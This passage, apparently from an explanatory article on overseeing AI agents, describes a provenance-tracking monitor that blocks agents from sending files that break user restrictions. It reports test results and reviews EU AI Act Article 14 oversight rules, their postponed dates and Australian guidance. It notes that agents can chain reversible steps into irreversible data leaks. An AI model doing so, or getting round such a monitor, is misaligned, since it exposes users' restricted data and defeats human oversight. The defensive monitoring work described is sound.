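Labeling each tool accurately isn't enough, because an agent can combine reversible steps into an irreversible action. In the auditor example from Hossain and colleagues, copying the invoice rows into a file is easy to reverse, but sending the file is not.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records where each file's contents may have come from. A new file inherits the history of everything the agent read to create it, even if the agent copied only part of that material. Before the agent sends the file, the monitor checks this history against the user's restrictions and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. The strict version blocks violations and unknowns.

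In tests, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it was used as a gate for one agent, the share of unsafe effects that got through fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. The monitor needs a trustworthy record of every step, which many products lack when an agent works across several services. The session-aware gate in the replay is a cruder alternative, because it treats any data the agent has read as something the agent might leak.

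### What official texts require

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, whose current text appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers high-risk AI systems. This legal category includes many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. An agent that maintains an online shop's code would usually fall outside this category.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risks and the system's level of autonomy. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and to stop the system safely. A provider could reasonably count tested rollback toward the ability to reverse an output, but the article doesn't make rollback a general substitute for prior approval.

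Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action in advance either. Its clearest requirement for prior confirmation applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces from a distance. Before an organization acts on a match, at least two qualified people must separately confirm it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum.

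These obligations don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems (National Law Review, 2026). For AI built into regulated products, they will apply from August 2, 2028 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies deals with agents more directly, but it doesn't say that a rollback tool can replace a required approval either. Neither text rules out letting an agent make minor, recoverable changes without asking first.
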